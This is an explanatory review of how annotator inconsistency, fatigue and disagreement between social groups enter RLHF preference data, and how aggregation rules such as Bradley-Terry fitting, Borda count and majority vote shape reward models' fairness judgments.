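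On average, people departed from their more common choice 6% to 20% of the time. They were less consistent when a case involved real trade-offs than when nearly all the details favoured one patient. People who weighed more factors were also less consistent, and those who took longer to answer were modestly less consistent. Careless clicking would not explain either pattern. Keswani and colleagues also excluded people who failed attention checks, and the least committed participants had probably dropped out before the third session.

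*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller test with chatbot replies. Ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

Someone whose repeated answers match only 68% of the time can still have a fairly clear preference. If they pick reply A four times out of five, two of their choices will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be reasonable. By the same calculation, the departures in the kidney study imply that people's repeated answers would match roughly 68% of the time on the hardest scenarios and 89% on the easiest.

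### Fatigue and distress

An annotator's state during the work could also change the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit for this. They have not yet measured annotators, and their numbers are illustrative. Their definition of state includes attention, but their predictions are about distress. They expect annotators under sustained strain to prefer replies that comfort and validate the user. They make no specific prediction about fatigue or fairness judgments.

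Its most useful argument is about averages. If a share f of the judgments come from people in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing reply A by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a 50% probability of choosing A becomes 53%. Adding more annotators under the same conditions would not remove this shift, just as it would not remove differences between group averages.

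In the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the probability that A is preferred to B from 50% to 53% changes the gap between their reward scores by about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. For an ideally trained model with a penalty strength β of 0.1, the odds of producing A instead of B would increase by a factor of e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured that correlation among annotators of chatbot replies.

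Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of one language model to test whether their measures of emotional style work on the model's replies. The pilot would not show whether annotators' states influenced the training data. To find that out, a developer would need records of what each annotator had seen and how long they had worked, or an experiment that varied those conditions.

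### When filtering removes the wrong people

Unstable answers are harder for a model to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained separate models to predict each person's kidney choices. One standard method's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasons both changed than for people who were stable in both. Developers who see such results will be tempted to discard the unstable group.

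But many of those people were weighing more of the facts. Someone who considers only life expectancy will choose consistently, while someone who also considers dependants, waiting time and the risk of rejection will face more choices where the options seem nearly equal. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore move the data towards simple rules. The problem is worse if the developer measures consistency across similar items, as in the harm analysis. By that standard, the participants in the scholarship experiment who considered students' disadvantages would have looked inconsistent.

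Filtering out inconsistent answers would not remove every bad one. A person who calls every reply unfair is consistent, and so is one who misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding answers that reflect no opinion and giving partial weight to those formed on the spot. They did not test whether either step improves a reward model, and Ali and colleagues saw a benefit from keeping all ratings. But a filter based on the inconsistency ratio might not remove many more people from one group than from another, because race, gender, politics and other traits hardly predicted that ratio in PluriHarms.

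Developers can also lose the difficult cases by filtering judgments instead of people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments, 291 of 821, for its main analysis. This filter is defensible for predicting clear preferences, but in fairness data the close calls may be the ones where people's values differ.

A safer rule would be to discard annotators only if they frequently contradict themselves on exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough for a developer to identify someone who answers almost at random but not to rank the rest reliably. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true self-agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere between about 60% and 95%.

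### A minimal design

To separate the four sources, a study must give everyone the same items and include enough people in each group. For example, 50 women and 50 men could judge the fairness of the same 100 chatbot replies. A week later, each person would judge 40 of them again, 20 with identical wording and 20 with a reworded question or reply, chosen at random for each person. Independent readers should first confirm that the rewording keeps the meaning. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would fail Ghafouri and colleagues' standard because it adds a criterion.

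After giving their overall judgment, annotators would also answer narrower questions about some replies: whether the reply contains a stereotype, treats similar people alike, or favours one side of an argument. The developer should record the time and position of each item in the session to detect any drift towards harsher or simpler answers.

Suppose annotators give the same answer to 85% of exact repeats and 75% of reworded ones. The 10-point difference is due to wording. Suppose also that two people of the same gender agree on 70% of the replies, and a woman and a man on 62%. Even two people with identical views would agree only about 85% of the time, because each sometimes answers inconsistently. Of the 38 points of disagreement between a woman and a man, 15 would come from this inconsistency, 15 from individual differences within each gender, and 8 from the difference between the groups.

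To find out why annotators wavered, the developer would look at which replies they changed their minds about. Frequent changes on greetings and plain facts suggest that annotators had no opinion, while changes on replies with both strengths and weaknesses suggest that they formed opinions on the spot. The narrower questions help to explain the 8 points. If women and men give the same answers about stereotypes and equal treatment but differ on "fair", they are using the word differently or giving its parts different weight, and short interviews could show which. If they also differ on the narrower questions, a clearer definition of fairness probably won't make them agree.

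The design adds at least 40% to the number of judgments, so a developer would probably run it on a sample. Ghafouri and colleagues' cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeats are enough to measure how much annotators' answers vary, but they cannot show whether annotators were reacting to the wording or reading "fair" in different ways.

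## What is lost when judgments are combined into one label

The remaining annotators may disagree about what is fair even after a developer removes careless answers, but standard training still gives each reply one score. This scoring uses the same mathematics whether annotators judged fairness, helpfulness or harm, so an example with invented numbers can show how it affects fairness judgments.

### Two groups and one score

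Suppose many annotators say which of two replies, A or B, is fairer, and a share p of the answers favour A. The developer looks for the gap d between the two reward scores that best fits these answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability of choosing A is σ(d), so the average penalty per answer is

−p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this penalty is σ(d) − p. It reaches zero, and the penalty its lowest point, when the predicted probability equals the actual share. Solving for d gives

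d = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled share, and nothing else about the annotators affects it.

Now suppose 70% of the annotators belong to a group whose members choose A with probability 0.6, and 30% belong to a group whose members choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled share choosing A is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so d is −0.20 and B gets the higher score. If the developer recruits 85% from the first group and 15% from the second, the share is 0.525, d is 0.10 and A gets the higher score, even though neither group's preferences have changed. A scores higher whenever the first group makes up more than 80% of the pool.

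The same switch can happen without any change in recruitment if the second group makes up 30% of the people but supplies only 15% of the answers. According to Stanford's chapter, high-volume annotators dominate the data used in RLHF. A developer can correct for this by giving more weight to each answer from the second group, but only if the data include the group each answer came from.

Pooling the answers also differs from averaging the groups' scores. If the developer fitted scores to each group separately, the gap would be 0.41 in favour of A in the first group and 2.20 in favour of B in the second. If the developer then averaged these gaps by group size, the first group would have to make up about 84% of the pool for A to win, instead of the 80% required when the answers are pooled. Neither threshold is obviously the right one. The second group's large gap might mean that its members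 feel strongly, or only that nearly all of them share a mild preference.

### Recorded and unrecorded context

A pooled share can also combine judgments made in different scenarios. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a career break off a CV. Reply A says yes, and reply B says to explain it. When annotators believe that a job applicant is asking, 80% call A fairer. When they believe that an employer is writing advice for applicants, 20% do. If the two scenarios are equally common and the data don't record them, the pooled share is 50% and the reward gap is zero. The reward model then scores the replies as equally fair, which is wrong in both scenarios.

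If the prompt includes the scenario, the reward model can learn a gap of 1.39 in favour of A for the applicant and the same gap in favour of B for the employer. The annotators' answers are the same whether or not the prompt includes the scenario. But the chatbot also needs this information when people use it. If a user doesn't explain who they are, the chatbot has to ask, guess or fall back on the average.

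*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies voting theory to AI training. It reports that with only one comparison from each annotator, researchers can't tell whether annotators are generally indifferent or evenly split between two firm camps, however many take part. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

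While preparing an experiment for *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The data given to the reward model did not record whether annotators had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. But most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so reward models could use the prompts to identify those comparisons and apply the right standard.

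To properly hide which standard each label followed, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels.

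These figures measure harm, not fairness, and they don't isolate the effect of hiding the question. To isolate it, the researchers would have needed to train another model on the same mixed labels with the question stated in each prompt. Rewarding helpfulness may itself have caused some of the increase from 3.7% to 25.1%.

### How training enlarges a small lead

A small reward gap can have a large effect on the finished chatbot. Under the formula behind DPO, the ideal trained model multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. For two replies, this means

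new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^(d/β)

With a gap of 0.10 and β = 0.05, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. If the starting model produced A and B equally often, the trained model would produce A about 88% of the time. The developer obtained this gap by recruiting 85% of annotators from the first group, when only 52.5% of the answers favoured A.

| Penalty strength β | A's share of replies, 70/30 pool | A's share of replies, 85/15 pool |
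|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 88% |

*Assumes that the starting model produces A and B equally often and no other replies.*

The chatbot would reproduce the annotators' split with β = 1, but with β = 0.05 the change in recruitment turns A from a rare answer into the usual one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows more generally that as the penalty weakens towards zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring replies. Halpern and colleagues call a similar narrowing "preference collapse", in which training amplifies majority views and makes replies less varied.

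If the starting model produced A just 1% of the time, the same multiplier of 7.4 would raise A's share to only about 7%. The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward scores, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. The formula describes a perfectly trained model, which real training only approximates.

### Three replies and the Borda count

The fitted scores can match the annotators' split exactly when there are two replies, but with three or more, one score per reply often can't match the split on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model then ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of beating the others.

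Halpern and colleagues' theorem assumes that the developer picks pairs at random and has unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model can give any reply any score. In their proof, each reply's predicted win rate at the best fit, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent. Of any two replies, the one with the higher actual average must therefore have the higher score, even if the predictions for particular pairs are wrong.

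Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from fairest to least fair, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others in a majority vote, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages gives B a score about 0.31 above A's. The reward model would then predict that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do.

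This may be a good outcome. Forty percent of annotators rank A as the least fair reply, while nobody ranks B last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours replies that are widely acceptable over those with strong support and strong opposition, so it can protect a minority that a majority vote would ignore. But it also favours bland replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that models can come to feel like "the safe average" partly because of this arithmetic, and not only because developers trained them to be cautious. When there are only two replies, the Borda count no longer protects the minority, because the winner is the majority's choice.

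The order of A and B depends on C, which no annotator considers the fairest. Without C, A would win. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for developers who sample some replies more often than others. Under this version, A stays ahead as long as C makes up less than a fifth of the replies drawn for comparison. If the model generating the replies produces many paraphrases of C, B moves ahead, although nobody's view of A or B has changed. The survey describes a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives near-duplicates less weight.

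Real reward models don't meet the theorem's third condition. They score replies from shared features, so changing the score of one reply changes the scores of similar ones. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple model of this kind can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. The Borda count therefore describes only approximately what reward models tend to do.

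*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to contradict the theorem: RLHF does respect majority votes if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the majority on each pair is then presumably just one person's answer, so training would respect the recorded answers but often not the majority of annotators. If a different random annotator judges each of the three pairs above, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the answers form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

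### A reason to misreport

The 60% who think A is the fairest reply could make it win by lying about C. Suppose 24 of every 100 annotators, all supporters of A, falsely say that C is fairer than B. B's win rate against C drops from 100% to 76%, and its average drops from 70% to 58%. A's average is still 60%, so A now wins. These annotators misreport how B compares with C because they care more about A beating B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count.

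Paid annotators probably have little reason to misreport their judgments, since they rarely know which other replies are in the data and may never use the finished chatbot. An organised group of users who rate replies inside a chatbot would have more to gain, though the theorem doesn't show that anyone has tried. Repeating questions would not catch such a group, because its members could give the same false answer each time.

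Averaging scores has a similar problem, because an annotator who thinks a reply deserves 60 out of 100 can give it 100 to pull the average up. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory shows that with three or more possible winners, every rule that always names a single winner either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards dishonesty. A developer can still reduce the incentive to answer dishonestly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses the median of several fitted models and is approximately proof against strategic answers.

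### How far the average can fall short

Comparisons record which reply people prefer but not how much they prefer it. In the example with three replies, the same rankings could come from either of these sets of scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First case:** scores from the 60% | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Scores from the 40% | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| **Second case:** scores from the 60% | 75 | 70 | 20 |
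| Scores from the 40% | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 70 | 20 |

Option A has the higher average in the first case and B in the second. The Borda count picks B both times, so it is wrong in the first case, while a majority vote picks A both times and is wrong in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

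Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority then has slightly less to read, but poorer students may miss out on money they need to attend college.

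Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can get. They assume that each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose by their own Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(k × (value of A − value of B))

The number k measures how reliably people choose the reply that is better for them. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength.) If people pick a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest.

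With k at 4.6 and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, so in the worst case users get at most about 43% of the best achievable average. The proof uses populations like this one. For 19% of users, reply A is worth 1 and every other reply is worth 0. For the other 81%, A is worth 0 and every other reply is worth 0.1. When A is compared with another reply, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second group about 39% of the time, so every comparison comes out at 50%. A is worth 0.19 on average and each other reply 0.08, but the developer cannot tell from the pooled answers which reply has the higher average.

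Nash learning from human feedback reaches the 2.34 limit. This method trains a model to win at least half the votes in a head-to-head comparison with any other model, rather than to maximise a score. For ordinary RLHF without a drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of about 5.5, the square of 2.34, provided the developer draws the two replies in each pair independently. Both figures describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the three-reply example, Nash learning would pick A, which is the worse choice under the second set of scores.

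Adding the drift penalty can make RLHF much worse, with losses that grow exponentially as k rises. This happens when the comparisons mostly involve a reply that the starting model almost never produces. The scores for A and B then mainly reflect how each does against that rare reply, while the trained model has to choose between A and B. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss, not disagreement among users as such. When the comparison data match the starting model's own replies, a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be has a guarantee within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer who reuses old comparisons of another model's replies would have less protection.

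The guarantee for all users doesn't cover each group separately. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start with a case in which half of the users value only A and the other half value only B. A chatbot that responds the same way to everyone can provide an average value of at most 0.5, while one that adapts its responses to each user's group can reach 1. They give a method that extends the best possible guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, as long as the developer records group membership and the chatbot can use it.

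The method was tested on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This means the best single policy for that group would have been worth 8% more than what the group got, instead of 28% more. The method comes close to the best possible result when a group's members share a favourite, but the worst-case guarantee does not improve if membership is unrelated to preferences. Race and gender predict individual annotators' judgments only weakly, so recording them might help less with fairness than these results suggest.

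These welfare results need care when applied to fairness because they treat one person's 0.8 as worth the same as another's and let one user's gain make up for another's loss. A reply that stereotypes a small group could score well on average because most users enjoy it. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Gölz and colleagues leave the extension from average value to fairness as an open question.

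### Four ways to combine judgments

The rule for combining judgments determines what information reaches the reward model. The last column below shows the result for the three replies, which 60% of annotators rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A.

| Rule | What it keeps | What it discards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | The winner | The size of the split and who disagreed | A |
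| Averaging scores | The average strength of opinion | The spread of opinion and who disagreed | A or B, depending on the scores |
| Keeping only pairs with 80% agreement | Clear verdicts | Contested pairs, and small minorities on the other pairs | B over C, with no data on A |
| Keeping every comparison | The size of the split | Who disagreed and whether they wavered, once the developer fits one score | B |

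A majority vote gives the disputed lynching-tree reply the same "unsafe" label it would have received if all the annotators had agreed. Halpern and colleagues note that when developers take majority votes before fitting the reward model, the model ranks replies by how many other replies they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule).

Majority labels also exaggerate how much annotators agree. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing A, and panels of five judge many similar pairs. A wins in about 68% of the panels, so the fitted reward gap between A and B is 0.77, instead of the 0.41 that individual judgments would give. With very large panels, A wins every time and the best-fitting gap has no upper limit. Training then widens A's lead further.

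Averaging is the only one of the four methods that uses the strength of people's opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to scores by ordinary least squares recovers the true average even when context is missing from the data, provided the scores reflect what the replies are worth to people. But an average of 50 could come from ten scores of 50, or from five scores of 0 and five of 100. People also use scales differently. Someone who never goes below 40 or above 60 has much less influence on the average than someone who uses the whole range, even if they care just as much.

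After consensus filtering removes contested pairs, the reward model still has to score contested replies during training. It extrapolates from the uncontested pairs rather than giving these replies a neutral score. The filter also completely hides the judgments of some minorities. If a group that makes up 15% of annotators unanimously calls a reply unfair and everyone else calls it fair, agreement is 85%, and the reply passes an 80% filter as fair. If the group made up 25%, the filter would remove the reply. In both cases, the group's objection is missing from the reward model's training data.

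Keeping every comparison preserves more than combining them into one label, but training still uses only the split between answers. The fitting penalty depends only on how many answers favour each reply, so a hundred separate answers, 45 of them for A, produce the same reward gap as a single record of 45% for A. To keep more than the split, the developer also has to record who gave each answer and use a model that takes this into account.

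### When one label does little damage

For many pairs, none of these choices changes which response is favoured. A pooled share is a weighted average of the groups' shares, so if 95% of one group and 80% of another call A fairer, the pooled share lies between 80% and 95% whatever the mix of annotators. A majority vote, an 80% filter and a model fitted to every comparison would all favour A. Groups probably agree in this way when they compare an obvious slur with a polite refusal. The pairs at risk are those where most of one group favours A and most of another favours B, or where the answer depends on a missing scenario.

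Random error is also fairly harmless if there is enough data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank replies by their true averages if the unrecorded influences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every reply. Occasional careless clicks nearly meet this condition. Disagreement between social groups usually doesn't, because it is concentrated on particular replies, such as the one in the lynching-tree exchange.

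Differences in strictness between annotators don't affect comparisons. An annotator who finds every reply a little less fair than other people do will still put the replies in the same order. But when the task is to label each reply "fair" or "unfair", the same annotator can change the result, because a small difference in strictness moves borderline replies from "fair" to "unfair".

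## What models learn from different groups' judgments

In theory, a different mix of annotators can produce a different chatbot. Ali and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning seven small language models (training existing models a little further) on ratings from their survey of replies about gender. They used the annotators' ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness but not their ratings of gender stereotypes, so the experiments show how models respond to different people's ratings but don't test fairness directly.

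### Training on one group's ratings

The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions without the usual safety training. For each comparison, Ali and colleagues trained one copy of a model on one group's ratings and another copy on the same number of ratings from a second group. They used DPO, with the higher-rated reply in each pair as the preferred one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

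| Ratings used for training | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White instead of Black annotators' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini labeled about five more replies per hundred as emotionally aware. That is fairly large compared with the 0.083 increase from training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings. The toxicity difference is proportionally smaller, about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

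The p-values come from pooling the seven models, which apparently all learned from the same sets of ratings. They are evidence that the differences recur across models, but not that the differences would recur with other annotators. The 138 Black annotators rated five replies each, giving 690 ratings per question for a pool of 1,761 replies. A random sample of 690 ratings from White annotators would miss at least 60% of the replies those Black annotators rated. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore arise because the two groups rated different replies. Training on two random samples of White annotators would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

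The emotional awareness results are also surprising, because Black and conservative annotators gave higher ratings for emotional awareness in the survey, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous ratings alone probably don't explain this, since adding a point to every rating leaves the order of the replies unchanged. These annotators might give the top rating more often, which would produce more ties and leave less to learn from. Or their standard for emotional awareness might differ from the one used in GPT-4o-mini's scoring. In that case, a model could learn Black annotators' preferences perfectly and still score lower.

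The toxicity scores have the same problem. Suppose a model trained on men's ratings keeps making a coarse joke that most men find harmless and most women find insulting. A high toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini would match the women's judgment. That judgment may be right, but the score would not show that it is, because GPT-4o-mini was given almost the same definition of toxicity as the annotators, who still disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies.

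Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores against those of two human experts on 50 replies and report 85% agreement. They don't say how close two scores had to be to count as agreement, and two experts can't represent the groups being compared. Having women and men rate both models' replies would be more informative. If each group found the model trained on its own ratings less toxic, there would be no neutral answer to which model was safer. The researchers also didn't score the trained models for helpfulness, so a model could have become less toxic partly by saying less.

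### Keeping, averaging or discarding ratings

How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. The table below shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning. The label counts are derived from the paper's figures for ratings, replies and disagreement.

| Ratings used for training | Labels available | Toxicity reduction |
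|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| The majority vote for each reply | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rating for each reply | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But the methods had very different amounts of data. The unanimous replies provided about a twentieth as many labels as the full set of ratings, so we can infer little about the quality of unanimous labels from the weak result for consensus. More data can also mean more training steps, which would move a model further from its starting point regardless of the labels.

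Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because both produce one label per reply. Majority voting was at a disadvantage here because each reply had only about three ratings on a five-point scale. Suppose three annotators answer 1, 4 and 5. The average rounds to 3, but there is no majority, so the researchers would pick one of the three ratings at random. Two annotators who disagree also produce a tie. These random picks probably explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single rating. A vote among 50 annotators might have done much better.

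Averaging ratings removes the disagreement about a reply, as majority voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment therefore supports using the information in all the ratings, but not the claim that training has to preserve disagreement. Even with every rating, the models learned only one score per reply because they were trained with DPO.

The comparison of rating scales also partly reflects how much information each version kept. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a binary one. All the annotators answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers later merged their answers to create the other two versions, dropping neutral answers from the binary one, so the results don't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

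Merging ratings also removes training pairs. Five replies to the same prompt, rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, can form ten pairs in which one reply is rated higher than the other. Merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 leaves eight pairs, and dropping the neutral reply as well leaves four. The advantage of the five-point scale over the binary one was statistically significant (p = 0.0141). The paper gives almost the same p-value (0.0140) for the much smaller advantage over the three-point scale but calls it marginal, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

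Models seem to have learned something general from either kind of rating. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, close to the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings. Training on emotional awareness ratings alone reduced toxicity by about 0.146.

Stereotyping may not have fallen, though. When annotators rated a reply as emotionally aware, they also rated it as stereotyped 33.5% of the time. One reply in the data answered an insulting question about women by praising them as "caring, compassionate, and nurturing". A model rewarded for warmth could learn to give more compliments like this, which some people would call stereotypes.

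### Classifiers trained on judgments of equal treatment

Lerner and colleagues trained models on judgments much closer to fairness. Their classifiers predict whether annotators would find it unfair to delete one of two near-identical comments and keep the other. Classifiers trained only on the 1,500 contentious pairs did no better than chance, so the researchers also used pairs from an earlier collection. That collection contained few personal views, so they trained on annotators' guesses about the average American's view instead.

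They trained a separate classifier for each group and tested each one on the answers of several groups. The classifiers were built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "unfair" answers and the share of "not unfair" answers that a classifier predicts correctly. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Whose answers the classifier predicts | Trained on that group | Trained on the opposite group | Trained on everyone |
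|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| White annotators | 66.5% | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 38 or over | 59.1% | 62.9% | 66.0% |

White annotators and people under 38 were the only groups for whom training on the group's own answers gave clearly better accuracy than training on the opposite group's. About two-thirds of the annotators were White, so the classifier trained on their answers also had more data than the one trained on non-White annotators' answers. The gender differences were within the margins of error. The political affiliation of the annotators who supplied the training data changed accuracy by less than two percentage points for any party's answers.

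The design may hide some of the effect of training on different groups. A classifier gives each pair of comments a score and answers "not unfair" if the score passes a cut-off. Lerner and colleagues adjusted this cut-off for each group they tested, which corrects for one group giving that answer more often for every pair. The accuracy figures therefore mainly reflect whether groups rank the pairs differently. A company would probably use one cut-off for everyone, so differences in overall strictness would matter too.

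The age results may also contain an error. The paper reports that 54% of the annotators in the combined data were under 38, but only 17% of the people counted in its intersectional groups were (438 of roughly 2,600). The new survey alone had about 450 people under 38. These figures would be consistent if nearly everyone from the earlier collection had been put in the older category by mistake. The "older" answers would then mostly concern the less contentious pairs, which could explain why every classifier in the age comparison predicted them better and why the younger group disagreed much more among themselves (unalikeability of 0.36, compared with 0.12).

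Other studies differ on whether knowing an annotator's demographics helps a model. Lerner and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which this information greatly improved predictions of individual hate speech judgments. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues in which a fine-tuned Llama model did better than models that saw only the text, but did not benefit from the demographics.

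### One vote for each group's classifier

The classifier trained on everyone gives every answer equal weight, so large groups influence it most. Lerner and colleagues also tried an ensemble, a set of classifiers that vote on each prediction, with one classifier for each of two genders, two racial categories, two age groups and three political affiliations. The classifiers for White and non-White annotators therefore had one vote each, although non-White annotators were a third of the total.

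The researchers compared the two approaches on 24 intersectional groups, such as White independent women aged 38 or over. The ensemble was significantly more accurate for nine groups, and the pooled classifier was not significantly more accurate for any. For the women in that example, the ensemble's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 63.2% for the pooled classifier.

Three of the nine improvements are less impressive because they only raised accuracy from below chance to between 50% and 55%. One of these three was for a group of just five people. The other six improvements were all for annotators aged 38 or over, the category with the doubtful counts.

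The improvement may come from combining classifiers rather than from weighting groups equally. Several classifiers voting together often make fewer mistakes than one, even when the training data isn't divided by social group. The ensemble also helped groups that the pooled data already represented well, raising accuracy for White annotators as a whole from 63.0% to 68.4%. The study did not compare it with an ensemble of nine classifiers trained on random subsets of the same sizes. If that ensemble did equally well, a developer could get the same benefit without recording anyone's race or politics.

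### Whose judgments reward models match

Reward models are closer to chatbot training than these classifiers are. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of nine public reward models with annotators' preferences in PRISM. For each pair of replies, they checked whether the reward model gave the higher score to the one the annotator preferred, and then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. PRISM records how much people like replies, so the study doesn't test fairness judgments.

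The gap between a reward model's highest and lowest agreement rates across groups was largest for religion, at 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. It was 3.5 to 8.4 points for ethnicity and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. However, the data include about ten religious groups and only three genders, and the gap tends to grow with the number of groups. If a reward model truly agreed with every group 65% of the time, and each group supplied 100 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points among ten groups and about 8 among three.

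The groups in PRISM are not very small, and the religion gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, the 10.1-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The other p-values are probably too low, because an annotator who scores four replies to one message supplies six overlapping comparisons.

PRISM's annotators also wrote their own messages, so the groups judged different conversations. A reward model could match Muslim annotators' scores less closely because it gives their preferences too little weight, because these annotators asked about more contested subjects, or because their scores were less consistent.

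A reward model that agrees equally with every group isn't necessarily good. One that gave random scores would agree with each group about half the time and have almost no gap between groups. Li and colleagues reduced one reward model's average gap from 5.5 to 3.1 points by training it to give similar scores to replies written from different groups' perspectives. After this training, its score fell from 94.5 to 86.1 on a reasoning test and from 84.9 to 73.9 on a test of difficult chat comparisons.

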